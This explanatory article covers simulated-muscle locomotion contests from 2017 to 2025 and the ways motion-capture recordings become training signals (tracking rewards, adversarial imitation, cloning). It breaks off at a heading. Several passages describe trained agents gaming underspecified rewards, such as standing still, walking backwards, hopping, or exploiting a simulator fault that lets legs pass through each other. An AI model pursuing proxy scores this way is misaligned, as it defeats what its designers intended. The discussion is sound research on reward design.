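# Human motion-capture data and imitation in musculoskeletal locomotion competitions

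## Why did a high score not require a human gait?

Musculoskeletal locomotion competitions are machine-learning contests in which teams control a simulated human body by stimulating its muscles. The first large one, Learning to Run, took place in 2017 at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference. Its organisers, from Stanford and two other universities, held another in 2018 and a third in 2019. A second series, MyoChallenge, began in 2022 and uses far more detailed bodies. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) gave the practical reason for these contests: a simulation that moves as people do would help doctors plan surgery and engineers try out assistive devices before building them.

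The competitions had no direct way to score how closely a simulated body moved like a person. They scored distance, speed or goals, and some bodies did very well while hopping, moving sideways or walking backwards. Some teams trained their simulated bodies to copy motion-capture recordings of real people. Whether copying solves the problem depends on what the problem was, which is easiest to see in the early contests because almost nobody used recordings in them.

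### Muscles, policies and rewards

A musculoskeletal model is a physics simulation of a skeleton with muscles on it. Rigid segments stand for the bones, joints connect them, and the muscles pull. The 2017 body was a simple one, with seven segments (pelvis, torso and head formed a single piece), 18 muscles and no sideways movement at all. Kidziński and colleagues give the force of each muscle as

$$F_{muscle} = F_{max}\,\big(a\, f_{active}(l)\, f_{velocity}(v) + f_{passive}(l)\big)$$

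Here $F_{max}$ is the muscle's strength, between 557 and 9,594 newtons, $l$ is its current length and $v$ is the speed at which that length changes. The functions $f$ represent three properties of muscle: how hard it can pull depends on its length, it pulls harder while lengthening than while shortening, and past a certain length it resists stretching even at rest. The activation, $a$, runs from 0 to 1.

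A controller sets activation indirectly, by sending each muscle an excitation, also a number from 0 to 1. Activation lags behind excitation, much as a real muscle needs time to build up force after a nerve signal arrives, so the controller has to send the command before the force is needed. The 2017 model had 18 muscles for six leg joints, so quite different patterns of excitation can produce much the same movement. Quite different movements can also carry the body forward at the same speed.

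Most teams trained their controllers by reinforcement learning, which is large-scale trial and error. *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation* (Song, Kidziński and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. The controller, called the policy, was usually a neural network in these contests. At each step it receives an observation of the body's state and returns an action, here the excitation of every muscle. The simulator then advances the body by a small time interval and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. In 2017 and 2018 an episode lasted at most ten seconds, or 1,000 steps.

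Apart from the physics, only the numerical reward guides the training. Nobody has a formula for moving like a person, so designers reward something they can measure, such as distance, and hope that human movement is the best way to get it. A measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designers want is called a proxy. A reward is underspecified if it gives nearly the same value to behaviour its designers want and behaviour they don't want.

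There was reason to hope that a model with a realistic body and a penalty for effort might develop a human gait by itself. Simulated humanoids in earlier benchmarks used motors at the joints and moved strangely, and Kidziński and colleagues conjectured that realistic muscles would bring more realistic movement. According to Song and colleagues, there is also a consensus that people use minimum effort in well-practised movements such as walking.

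### The contests and their rules on recordings

In 2017 the organisers asked for controllers built "without using any experimental data". They expected the main form of cheating to be tracking recorded or engineered movement. They scored entries on an obstacle course that no team had seen, where a controller that only replayed a recording would very probably fail.

The attitude to experimental data had changed a year later, when the organisers allowed teams to use it. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) lists the abundance of this data among the things that made the problem interesting. Most teams did not use it, but one that did came seventh. In 2019 the organisers themselves supplied data sets of human walking and running, but Song and colleagues report that none of the top three teams trained on reference motion.

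MyoChallenge uses a different and much faster simulator. The pages for its chase-tag contest (MyoChallenge, 2023) and its prosthetic-leg contest (MyoChallenge, 2024) have no rule about motion-capture recordings, but *MyoChallenge 2024* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists imitation learning among the techniques that entrants used. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings as optional and encourages teams to use public motion-capture collections such as AMASS.

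| Contest | Body | Task | Official score | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Run, 2017 | Flat (2D), 18 muscles | Run through an obstacle course | Metres covered in 10 s, minus a ligament penalty | Task excluded them |
| AI for Prosthetics, 2018 | 3D, prosthesis below the right knee, 19 muscles | Walk at a requested speed and direction | Closeness to the requested velocity, minus an effort penalty | Allowed |
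| Learn to Move, 2019 | 3D, 22 muscles | Follow velocity commands to two targets | Mean total reward over five trials | Organisers supplied them |
| MyoChallenge, 2023 | Legs, 80 muscles | Chase or evade an opponent in a 12 × 12 m arena | Leaderboard of points, score and time | No rule on the contest page |
| MyoChallenge, 2024 | Legs, prosthesis above the knee, 54 muscles | Cross varied terrain | Best score on the terrain task; separate award for physiology | No rule on the contest page |
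| MyoChallenge, 2025 | Legs and torso, 290 muscles | Score a penalty kick | Share of goals; effort separates teams within 10% of each other | Optional, with encouragement |

None of the listed scores measured how closely a gait resembled a person's. The closest criteria were ligament load and muscle effort, along with a separate prize in 2024. How much the scores favored a human gait therefore depended on the weight given to ligament load and muscle effort.

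### What the formulas were worth

In 2017 the penalty for ligament force had almost no effect on the score. Ligaments resist when a joint bends too far, so the organisers included the penalty to discourage movements that would injure a real runner. But they multiplied the force, summed over time, by only $10^{-7}$, a factor that Kidziński and colleagues admit was very low because of an early mistake in the system. A combined ligament force of 1,000 newtons, held for the full ten seconds, would have lowered a runner's score by one millimetre, when the best scores were above 40 metres.

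The 2018 contest had two rounds with different rewards. In Round 1 the body had to move forward at 3 metres per second, and Kidziński and colleagues give the total reward as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(9 - |v_x(s_t) - 3|^2\right)$$

where $v_x(s_t)$ is the forward velocity of the pelvis at step $t$. $T$ is 1,000 if the body stays up for ten seconds, and otherwise it is the step at which the pelvis drops below 0.6 metres. A body at exactly the right speed earns 9 per step. A body that stands still is off by 3 metres per second and earns $9 - 3^2 = 0$. So in Round 1 there was every reason to get moving.

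Round 2 decided the ranking. The requested velocity now started at 1.25 metres per second and changed about three times in an episode, each time by up to half a metre per second and by up to 22.5 degrees. The reward became

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T, \qquad r_t = 10 - \lVert \mathbf{v}_t - \mathbf{w}_t \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_{m,t}^2$$

where $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the horizontal velocity of the pelvis at step $t$ (forwards and sideways), $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the requested velocity, $a_{m,t}$ is the activation of muscle $m$, and $M$ is the number of muscles. The middle term is the squared size of the gap between the two velocities.

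An agent could score well by standing still. At a requested speed of 1.25 metres per second, the penalty for not moving is $1.25^2 = 1.5625$ per time step, which leaves 8.44 out of 10. If the requested speed never changed, an agent that stood still throughout would collect about 84% of the maximum. Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth, found that training produced agents that just stood there. In his own training reward, he multiplied the velocity penalty by eight and capped it at 12, which lowered the reward for standing still to $10 - 12 = -2$ per time step.

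The organisers included the effort term to try to keep the locomotion "as natural as possible". With all 19 muscles fully activated, it deducted $0.001 \times 19 = 0.019$ points per step, or 19 points in an episode worth 10,000. A speed error of 0.14 metres per second carried the same penalty. The top ten scores ranged from 9,981 down to 9,809, so the maximum effort penalty was about a ninth of the gap between first place and tenth.

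The rest of the formula depends only on the velocity of the pelvis. It has no term for the knees, the feet or the direction the body faces, so walking backwards at the requested velocity earns as much as walking forwards.

The NNAISENSE team, which came second, ended up with two trained policies that scored highly without a human gait. The "Dancer" sets off with its prosthetic leg, turns round during the first few steps and walks backwards for the rest of the episode. The "Jumper" lifts the prosthetic leg and hops on the healthy one for the full ten seconds. In the team's own tests, reported in its chapter of the volume by Kidziński and colleagues, the Dancer averaged 9,954.5 points and the Jumper 9,949.0. The difference of 5.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation of the Jumper's scores across trials, which was 15.1.

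The effort term was the only one meant to encourage natural movement, yet it slightly favoured hopping on one leg. The Dancer lost 6.9 points to it, and the Jumper lost 5.8.

Firework, the team that won in 2018, also ran into this problem when it trained a policy from scratch to walk at a low fixed speed. The body walked sideways like a crab, bumped along, or dragged a leg. The team judged none of these gaits natural and found them "nearly indistinguishable in the rewards".

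The organisers responded by making the penalty for effort far larger in 2019. In the formula Song and colleagues give, a second of walking earns a bonus of 10, while a second with all 22 muscles at full activation incurs a penalty of 22. The organisers also made most of the reward depend on travelling, so a body that stood still and took no steps would have collected 250 of a possible 1,500 points. Small weights were apparently not the whole problem, because the teams in second and third place still moved towards their targets with frequent side steps. Even the winner's gait, which Song and colleagues call relatively natural, was further from human walking than the motions of some older simulations.

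### Bad reward, stuck search, faulty simulator

Watching a strange gait is not enough to tell what caused it. After the 2017 contest, Kidziński and colleagues compared the joint angles of high-scoring entries with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated hips swung too far, the knees were too bent when the foot landed, and the knee bent most at about 80% of the stride, compared with about 65% in people. The organisers offered several explanations. The body might be too simple, since a hip that cannot swing outwards has to lift the leg higher to clear the ground. The reward might need other terms, such as one for energy. Very likely, nobody had found the best solution yet.

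These faults have different remedies. The way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if one part of the system were perfect.

If the body still hopped when the search found the best possible policy and the physics were flawless, the reward would be to blame. NNAISENSE thought the reward was probably the cause of its own two gaits, and pointed out that real humans get no reward for keeping a constant speed. A walking person's speed rises and falls within every stride, and the 2018 formula penalised deviation from the requested speed at every hundredth of a second. For example, a gait whose forward speed swings smoothly by 0.2 metres per second to either side of the requested speed loses an average of 0.02 per step, or 20 points an episode, which is more than the 11 points that separated second place from fourth. On that reading, the reward slightly discouraged human walking. In 2019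 the organisers compared averages over each footstep instead, so that speed could fluctuate as it does in people.

The same problem occurs outside the competitions. *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence* (2023), a paper on controlling a model of the whole human body, reports that training with a reward based simply on forward velocity still reaches a high reward, but with a very unnatural gait.

Even if the reward favours a natural gait, training may never reach one. Most of these algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so they can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though a very different policy would score higher. To get from a good hop to a good walk, a body would have to go through a lot of bad walking. NNAISENSE knew that its own method could not switch to a different way of walking once a gait had formed, so the team started 50 training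 runs in parallel and picked two gaits that performed well and looked different from each other. It developed these into the Dancer and the Jumper.

Other teams put more of the blame on policies that fell short of the optimum. The fifth-placed team agreed that the reward favoured bodies moving at the target velocity however odd their gait, but assumed that the optimal policy would not walk oddly. Song and colleagues explain the side steps of 2019 in the same way, arguing that natural gaits are more efficient and agile. The paper by that year's winning team, *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion* (2019), describes jumping and staggering gaits that appear when training simply sets a low target speed.

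Firework's results are the best evidence that the search got stuck, because Firework changed the training but kept the task the same. It first trained the body to run as fast as possible, then lowered the speed in stages. In the 2018 task, policies that started from the result scored higher, fell less often and looked more natural than policies trained from scratch, which still had a crab-like gait. So a better gait was available under the same reward, but training from scratch had not found it.

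Firework's remark that the rewards barely distinguished the gaits was about walking at one steady speed. In the real task, the requested velocity kept changing, and the crab-walkers tended to fall when it changed, which ended the episode and forfeited all later reward. Almost the same reward formula can therefore be underspecified on an easy version of a task and much less so on a hard one.

I would not put much weight on either diagnosis alone for the Dancer.

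Firework's model walked forwards and scored 9,981, while NNAISENSE's walked backwards and scored 9,950. Walking backwards was therefore probably not the highest-scoring gait possible, although the teams also used different algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. But the difference was only 31 points in about 10,000. When the reward barely distinguishes a strange gait from a human one, a search that has settled on the strange gait gains little by changing it, so the two faults make each other worse.

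A faulty simulator, by contrast, can let the body move in ways no real body could. The third-placed team of 2018 noticed early on that its agent tended to cross its legs, and that the simulator let one leg pass straight through the other. A better search would not have fixed this fault, and a reward for natural walking would at best have hidden it. The team added a penalty to its training reward that took effect when the legs swapped sides, computed from the positions of the head and the two feet relative to the pelvis. It is less certain whether the crossing was an exploit, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The team assumed that crossing led to a worse policy, in which case the agent was using a fault in the physics without gaining much reward from it.

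Recorded human movement can be used to change the reward, by adding points for moving like a person, or to start the search near a human gait without changing the goal. Neither use can stop one simulated leg from passing through the other.

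## How does a recording of a person become a training signal for a muscle model?

A motion-capture recording contains the positions of points on a person's body over time. A muscle model needs an excitation for every muscle, which cameras can't record. Some training methods need only the positions, while others also need an estimate of the excitations, which is much less reliable than the positions.

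### From markers to joint angles

In a motion-capture laboratory, a person moves while wearing small markers, and cameras around the room track each marker in three dimensions. To turn the marker positions into the movement of a skeleton, the software first needs a model skeleton that matches the person's size.

OpenSim's *Tutorial 3* explains how to fit a generic model to the recorded person. OpenSim is the open-source simulator of muscles and skeletons used in the 2018 contest. It compares distances between landmarks on the model with distances between the matching markers on the person. If two markers on the thigh are 44 centimetres apart on the person and 40 on the model, the software lengthens the model's thigh by a tenth. It also adjusts the mass of each segment. It then uses a recording of the person standing still to move the model's markers to where the real ones sat. Errors at this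 stage carry over into every later result.

The next step, inverse kinematics, finds the joint angles. For each frame, the software searches for the pose $q$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \,\lVert x_i^{exp} - x_i(q) \rVert^2$$

where $x_i^{exp}$ is the measured position of marker $i$, $x_i(q)$ is the position of the model's matching marker in pose $q$, and $w_i$ is a weight that the user chooses. OpenSim's *How Inverse Kinematics Works* defines the distance between the two positions as the marker error. It never reaches zero, partly because skin slides over bone. The OpenSim guidelines put the largest acceptable error at about 2 to 4 centimetres. For a sense of scale, an ankle marker that is 2 centimetres out, 40 centimetres below the knee, changes the knee angle by about 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees.

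The joint angles over all the frames make up the reference motion. The change from one frame to the next gives the joint speeds.

### Public collections and retargeting

Teams can use large public collections of recordings instead of capturing motion in a laboratory. AMASS, the Archive of Motion Capture as Surface Shapes, puts recordings from many sources into one format. Each frame gives the pose and shape of SMPL, a statistical model of the human body's surface.

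In *KINESIS*, Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025) assembled KIT-Locomotion, a set of walking and running clips, from this archive. They searched the clip descriptions in one of the archive's sources, the KIT Motion Dataset, for words such as "walk", "turn" and "run", then filtered the results for feasibility, diversity and length. The set has 1,054 clips, averaging about six seconds each and totalling 1.8 hours. The clips cover walking forwards and backwards, gradual turns, U-turns and running. None of these categories includes stairs or rough ground, so the set is of little direct use for a contest on varied terrain.

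SMPL was made to reproduce the outside of a body, and its joints don't sit quite where real joints do. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an SMPL joint is a statistical estimate of where the joint tends to lie beneath the skin, based on healthy bodies of average proportions. The paper warns that for a person with an unusual gait, the conversion could smooth away the features a clinician would want to study. *KinTwin* (2025), a paper on imitating both able-bodied and impaired movement, also criticises the SMPL family for lacking anatomically accurate joints.

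Retargeting fits the recording to the muscle model, which has different proportions and joints that bend in different ways. For a full-body model with 416 muscles, Li and colleagues first put both bodies in a T-pose, upright with the arms stretched out to the sides, and find the body shape, overall scale and joint offsets that line them up. They apply these corrections to every frame and use inverse kinematics to bring 17 landmarks on the muscle model, from the head to the toes, to their target positions. Finally, they resample the motion to 100 frames a second and correct frames in which the body floats or sinks into the floor.

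Li and colleagues compared two methods of fitting a model to recorded motion, using 972 clips of walking, turning and running. The first pulls the landmarks towards their targets without enforcing joint limits, and it left joints beyond their limits in 12.26% of frames. The second, adapted from robotics, enforces the limits and reduced that figure to 0.27%. Tendon length jumped suddenly in 30% of clips with the first method and 3% with the second, but the second took about three times as long per frame.

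After two billion simulation steps, policies trained on references from the first method had an average joint-angle error of 10.7 degrees, compared with 8.0 for the second. The two sets of policies completed 80% and 78% of unseen clips, a difference well within the variation between runs. So the flawed reference made the motion harder to copy accurately but didn't make the body fall over more often.

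### What the recording leaves out

Even perfectly accurate joint angles describe only how the body moves (kinematics), not the forces and joint torques that produce the movement (kinetics). Force plates in a laboratory floor can measure the force under each foot, but the pose and shape of an SMPL body contain no forces.

When researchers do have measured forces, the forces usually disagree with the movement. By Newton's second law, the total external force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. According to OpenSim's *How RRA Works*, noise in the recording and simplifications in the model (such as leaving out the arms) typically break this equality. The usual remedy is to add the missing force by hand:

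$$F_{ground} + F_{gravity} + F_{residual} = m\,a$$

The extra term comes from residual actuators, six imaginary motors that connect the pelvis to the ground. Three push the body along the axes of space and three twist it. If the recording gives a 75-kilogram person a vertical acceleration that is wrong by 0.2 metres per second squared, the residual actuators have to supply $75 \times 0.2 = 15$ newtons with no physical source. That is already in the range of 10 to 20 newtons that OpenSim's *CMC Best Practices* gives as the usual maximum.

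Researchers can shrink the residuals by shifting the model's centre of mass, correcting its weight and letting the recorded movement change slightly. OpenSim's residual reduction algorithm adjusts the centre of mass and the movement automatically, and recommends values for the weight. If the limits on the residuals are too tight, the movement stops resembling the recording, and if they are too loose, the imaginary motors do work that the muscles should do. *The quest for dynamic consistency* (Fox, 2024) compared several tools on recordings of people running at 5 metres per second, and the tools that left the smallest residuals took the longest to run.

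Without force measurements, the inconsistency shows up as feet that slide, hover or sink into the floor. Corrections can make the feet look right without making the movement physically possible for the model. In Li and colleagues' corrected walking and running clips, the deepest penetration of the floor averages only a millimetre or two. But they had to make every muscle five times as strong to get a good vertical jump, because the tendons in their simulator don't stretch and so can't store energy as real ones do.

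### Estimating the missing excitations

Computed muscle control (CMC) estimates the excitations that could have produced a recorded movement. Thelen and Anderson applied it to human walking in a 2006 paper, and OpenSim includes it as a standard tool. OpenSim's *How CMC Works* describes a three-step loop.

First, the software works out what accelerations would bring the model back to the recording. For a joint angle $q$, the desired acceleration is

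$$\ddot q^{*}(t+T) = \ddot q_{exp}(t+T) + k_v\big[\dot q_{exp}(t) - \dot q(t)\big] + k_p\big[q_{exp}(t) - q(t)\big]$$

where one dot marks a speed, two dots mark an acceleration and the subscript $exp$ marks values from the recording. The first term is the recorded acceleration. The second and third correct the model if it is moving too slowly or lagging behind. $T$ is about a hundredth of a second, because muscle force needs time to change. The choice $k_v = 2\sqrt{k_p}$ makes the errors die away without overshooting.

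Next, the software chooses muscle excitations that produce those accelerations. Many combinations would work, so it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose two identical muscles pull on the same joint and must together supply 0.6 units of excitation. Using one muscle alone gives a sum of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, while splitting the excitation equally gives $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, so the software splits it equally. The simulator then applies the excitations for one short interval, and the loop repeats from the model's new state.

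The sum of squares is an assumption about how people use their muscles, and it can't be confirmed from the recording. For example, someone who tenses opposing muscles to stiffen a knee will generally use more excitation than this rule assigns, even though the recorded knee angle is identical. OpenSim recommends comparing the result with electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity in a person's muscles.

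CMC can also use actuators that have no counterpart in the body. Residual actuators can still push on the pelvis, and weak motors called reserve actuators can add torque at each joint if the muscles are not strong enough. CMC penalises their use heavily in the sum it minimises. A reserve actuator with a strength of 1 newton-metre needs a control value of 10 to supply 10 newton-metres, which adds $10^2 = 100$ to the sum, while a fully excited muscle adds only 1. OpenSim recommends keeping peak reserve torque below 10% of the peak joint torque.

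A small artificial push at the pelvis may do no harm when a biomechanist analyses a single stride. It is more of a problem in a competition, where the simulated body has only its muscles to move it. Muscle excitations that worked with the push may let the body topple without it, and after a second of small errors the body could be far from the recorded stride.

### Rewarding the body for tracking the recording

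The most direct way to deal with the missing excitations is to reward the body for matching the recorded pose and let reinforcement learning find the commands. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) gave this approach the form that much later work follows. It trained a simulated humanoid with motors at its joints to walk, run and do backflips, each from a clip of about 0.5 to 5 seconds.

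For tasks such as walking in a requested direction, their reward at each step is

$$r_t = 0.7\,r_t^{I} + 0.3\,r_t^{G}$$

where $r_t^{G}$ is the task reward and $r_t^{I}$ is the imitation reward:

$$r_t^{I} = 0.65\,r_t^{p} + 0.1\,r_t^{v} + 0.15\,r_t^{e} + 0.1\,r_t^{c}$$

Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect match earns 1.

| Term | Formula | What the error measures | Example error | Value of term |
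|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, $r^p$ | $\exp(-2\sum_j \Delta\theta_j^2)$ | Joint orientations, in radians | One joint off by 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Velocity, $r^v$ | $\exp(-0.1\sum_j \Delta\omega_j^2)$ | Joint speeds, in radians per second | One joint off by 1 | 0.90 |
| End-effector, $r^e$ | $\exp(-40\sum_e \Delta p_e^2)$ | Positions of hands and feet, in metres | One foot off by 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Centre of mass, $r^c$ | $\exp(-10\,\Delta c^2)$ | Position of the centre of mass, in metres | Off by 0.1 | 0.90 |

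In the first row, 0.3 radians is about 17 degrees, and $\exp(-2 \times 0.3^2) = \exp(-2 \times 0.09) = 0.84$. If nothing else changed, that error would lower the total reward by $0.7 \times 0.65 \times 0.16$, or about 0.07. Because the task reward has a weight of only 0.3, it would have to rise by about 0.25, a quarter of its range, to make up for the loss. In practice the loss is larger, since a leg that bends differently also puts the foot in a different place.

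The weights therefore decide how far the body may depart from the recording to do its task. Some departure is usually necessary: when the humanoid had to kick a randomly placed target, copying alone hit it in 19% of trials, while both rewards together hit it in 99%. A tracking reward keeps acting until the designers remove it, and while it acts, it can change which policy is best. (Potential-based shaping, another kind of added reward, leaves the best policy unchanged.)

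This method needs only kinematics, which is a big advantage because joint angles transfer between bodies far better than commands do. Peng and colleagues copied the joint angles of the humanoid's reference motions onto a model of the Atlas robot, which is almost four times as heavy. Policies trained on Atlas with those references scored 0.988 out of 1 for walking and 0.846 for running. The humanoid's running policy, used on Atlas without retraining, scored only 0.013. The simulator enforced the physics during training on Atlas, so the new policies could learn commands for a body that had never made the recorded movement.

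A tracking reward must specify which frame of the recording to compare the body with. Peng and colleagues give the policy a phase variable, a clock that runs at a fixed rate from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. A body that stumbles therefore falls behind the reference if it takes extra time to recover. Fixed timing would also be awkward in a contest where the requested speed keeps changing. One way to loosen the timing is to use several clips and reward the body for whichever it matches best. With five clips of walking and turning, the humanoid mostly matched the forward walk while its heading stayed constant and moved closer to the turning clips when its heading changed.

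A reward for pose also gives the same score to all patterns of muscle activation that produce the same movement, including those that tense opposing muscles against each other. Simos and colleagues subtract a penalty for muscle activation to discourage this tensing, and Li and colleagues include a similar penalty. The recording doesn't show which pattern to choose, so in both cases the choice comes from the designers' penalty.

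### Starting mid-stride and stopping early

A tracking reward barely changes with small improvements when the body is far from the reference. If four joints are each off by 1 radian, the pose term is $\exp(-8)$, or about 0.0003. Bringing one of them a tenth of a radian closer raises it by less than 0.0002. An untrained policy falls over almost at once, so without intervention it would spend most of its time in this flat region.

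Reference state initialisation (RSI) starts each training episode from a pose sampled at random from the reference motion. Peng and colleagues explain the benefit with a backflip. If the body always starts on the ground, the policy has to learn a carefully timed jump before it receives the high reward for turning over in the air, and until it can land, jumping only lowers its score. With RSI, some episodes begin in mid-air and others just before landing, so the policy can learn the end of the movement before it has mastered the start. In walking, RSI also lets a policy practise pushing off with the left foot before it can reliably step with the right.

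To start an episode this way, the simulator needs the body's complete state. The recording gives the joint angles and speeds. Simos and colleagues ran inverse kinematics on several frames of every clip only to get starting poses in the muscle model's own joint angles. But the recording doesn't include muscle activations or fibre lengths, so designers have to estimate those with a method like CMC or start from a guess. A wrong guess about activation should matter only briefly. With the time constants that Li and colleagues use, a muscle that starts at 50% activation and receives no excitation falls to about 7% in a tenth of a second.

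Reference state initialization (RSI) applies only during training, so the final policy has to start from whatever position the contest sets. In 2018 that position was standing. A policy trained only from mid-stride starts has had no training in going from standing to walking, which the eighth-placed team, in its chapter of the volume by Kidziński and colleagues, described as the hardest part of the episode.

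Early termination, which ends an episode once it has gone wrong, also improves the training data. Peng and colleagues stop an episode when the head or torso touches the ground, so a fall forfeits all later reward, as it did in the 2018 contest. Without this rule, much of the early data would show a body struggling on the floor, and the network would use capacity on states that are no use for walking. Ablations by Peng and colleagues suggest that starting mid-motion and stopping early both matter most for acrobatic movements.

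Designers can end a training episode when the body falls, which requires no recording. With a reference motion, they can also end it when the body strays too far from that motion. Simos and colleagues stop as soon as any tracked point is more than 0.15 metres from its target. This works only if the reward for each step is positive. If each step subtracted a point, a body that strayed with 500 steps left would avoid losing 500 points, so training would encourage straying. The exponentials in the tracking reward keep it above zero, and Simos and colleagues give this as one reason for using them.

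A tight limit can hurt learning, though. Li and colleagues trained policies with limits of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 metres and tested them all under the same conditions. After two billion steps, the policies with the tightest limit completed 66% of unseen clips, those with the 0.5-metre limit completed 81%, and those with the two loosest completed about 90%. The policies with the tightest limit also hadn't learned to make fast turns by then. Presumably a policy has to be allowed to make mistakes for a while to learn how to correct them. Like RSI, the limit applies only during training, but the policy may still avoid movements it never practised.

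### Adversarial imitation

A tracking formula fixes in advance how much a knee error matters compared with a foot error. Adversarial imitation replaces the formula with a classifier, a second neural network trained to distinguish recorded from simulated movement. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. The classifier trains on a mixture of recorded and simulated clips, and the policy then receives reward for movement that the classifier labels as recorded.

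A common version of the reward is

$$r_t = -\log\big(1 - D(s_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

where $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the change from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ came from a recording. If $D$ is 0.1, the reward is 0.11. If $D$ is 0.9, the reward is 2.30. As the policy improves, the classifier has to pick up on smaller differences, so the reward keeps changing during training.

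The original method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), compares pairs of states and actions, but motion capture doesn't include the actions. Later variants compare only states, so they can use ordinary recordings. *Exciting Action* (2024), a study of how a muscle-driven humanoid learns to walk, draws on this research.

The data can be a set of unlabelled clips. The policy doesn't have to match a particular frame at a particular time, so it can slow down, change stride or switch between recorded movements. This suits a task with changing speed commands better than following a single clip on a fixed clock. However, the designers no longer know exactly what they are rewarding. Peng and colleagues also judged, when they reviewed the method in 2018, that its results still fell short of standard computer animation.

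Like a tracking reward, the classifier can provide a training signal until the end of training, either alone or alongside the task reward. The finished policy runs without the classifier.

### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

Behaviour cloning treats control as the problem of predicting which action a demonstrator took in a given body state. With enough pairs of states and actions, ordinary supervised learning can train a model to do this quickly, without reinforcement learning or a hand-designed reward.

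A walking person supplies no actions that a muscle model could use, so the state-action pairs for cloning have to come from CMC or from another policy that already controls the same body. A cloned policy also learns only about states that the demonstrator visited. A small mistake takes the body slightly off course, where the policy's next prediction is worse, and the errors build up. Suppose that at each step a policy has only a 1 in 500 chance of making a mistake it can't recover from. Over 1,000 steps, the length of a full episode in 2018, it would survive about 14% of the time, since $0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135$.

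DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this problem by letting the learner make mistakes and having an expert correct them. The partly trained policy controls the body for a while. An expert then supplies the right action for each state the policy reached, and these pairs are added to the training data. After several rounds, the data includes the awkward positions the policy tends to reach and the actions for recovering from them.

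DAgger needs an expert that is available on demand. A recording can't supply a new action for a body that is leaning the wrong way. CMC could in principle compute one, but its answer might again depend on imaginary forces from residual actuators. Lance Rane, a 2018 competitor, tried cloning and DAgger with excitations from CMC, but it failed. He suggested that the residual actuators might be to blame, though he didn't test this separately. His result is weak evidence about cloning a capable muscle-driven policy, because that policy's actions would already work without residual actuators.

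Cloning often serves only to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. In that case, the demonstrations influence reinforcement learning only through the policy's initial weights.

### Pretraining followed by fine-tuning

Pretraining uses recordings on a larger scale. The designers first train one policy to track hundreds of clips, with the same rewards and starting poses as above. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a narrower task. The first stage takes a lot of computation, but the designers only have to run it once because they can fine-tune the resulting policy for many tasks.

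Computing time used to be the practical obstacle, because physics engines simulated muscles slowly on ordinary processors. *KinTwin* reports 8 billion simulation steps in two days on a graphics processor, compared with ten days for 1 billion in earlier work. Li and colleagues' larger model takes about 20 hours per billion steps, so the 10 billion steps used to train one of their policies would take more than eight days. Fine-tuning the general policy to a gentle dance or a wave takes less than 100 million steps, or about two hours, while a kick combined with a full turn takes around a billion.

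Those examples still have a reference motion for the new movement, but a competition task may have none. Simos and colleagues fine-tuned their policy to take penalty kicks and to reach target positions, and in the target-reaching task the body had no reference to follow. A policy that has learned to get its next pose from a recording needs a different input in that case, such as the target's location.

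If the new reward has no imitation term, it gives the policy no direct incentive to keep the human gait. The recordings then affect training only through what the policy has already learned, which researchers call a motion prior. Whether the prior lasts depends on the task reward. Further training will probably erode the human gait if another gait would score clearly better. If the scores would be nearly the same, the policy may well keep the human gait, through the same inertia that kept NNAISENSE's policies hopping and walking backwards in 2018.

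## What did imitation add to a 2018 prosthetic-walking entry?

Lance Rane, then a doctoral student at Imperial College London, came seventh in AI for Prosthetics with a score of 9,853. Kidziński and colleagues credit only his entry with imitating experimental data, although other teams could have done the same. The Signal Processing Society's notice of the contest, *AI for Prosthetics Challenge*, lists data sets of normal gait kinematics among the materials entrants received.

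The organisers wrote that the recordings guided Rane's controller towards typical human movement and made training quicker "by a few orders of magnitude". The evidence for typical human movement is Rane's own judgement of how his model walked, and the size of the speedup depends heavily on which other team he is compared with.

### One walk at three speeds

Rane started with motion-capture data of several strides of non-amputee walking in a straight line at 1.36 metres per second. He resampled the marker positions to make three clips with average pelvis speeds of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second. In the contest, every episode started with a requested speed of 1.25 metres per second, and the first change could lower it to 0.75 or raise it to 1.75 at most.

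Resampling presumably means playing the same strides slower or faster. People also change their step length when they change speed, so the slowest clip would be closer to ordinary walking in slow motion than to real slow walking. The forces wouldn't quite fit either, because slowing a movement by a factor of 1.8 divides its accelerations by about 3.3 while gravity stays the same. The muscle model may therefore have been unable to reproduce the clips exactly, though that matters less when the reward requires only a close match.

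The clips also had to fit a body with one prosthetic leg. In the contest's model, a prosthesis replaced the right shin and foot, and the three muscles that cross that ankle were missing. Rane matched the recorded markers to the model, leaving out those for the missing anatomy. He then used inverse kinematics to get joint angles and computed muscle control (CMC) to get each muscle's excitation, activation and length over time. He chose CMC because it was fast, simple and already available in OpenSim, though he acknowledged that slower methods could give more robust solutions.

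Cloning the excitations failed. Rane suspected that CMC's residual actuators caused the failure, and the prosthesis makes this more plausible. In the recording, calf muscles help push the body forward at both ankles, but the model has no muscles at its right ankle, so something else had to supply the missing push.

But cloning might have failed even with perfect excitations. In his 2020 doctoral thesis, *Prediction and control in human neuromusculoskeletal models*, Rane found that neural networks trained naively to imitate an optimal controller could not stably control a realistic simulated body.

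### How the training worked

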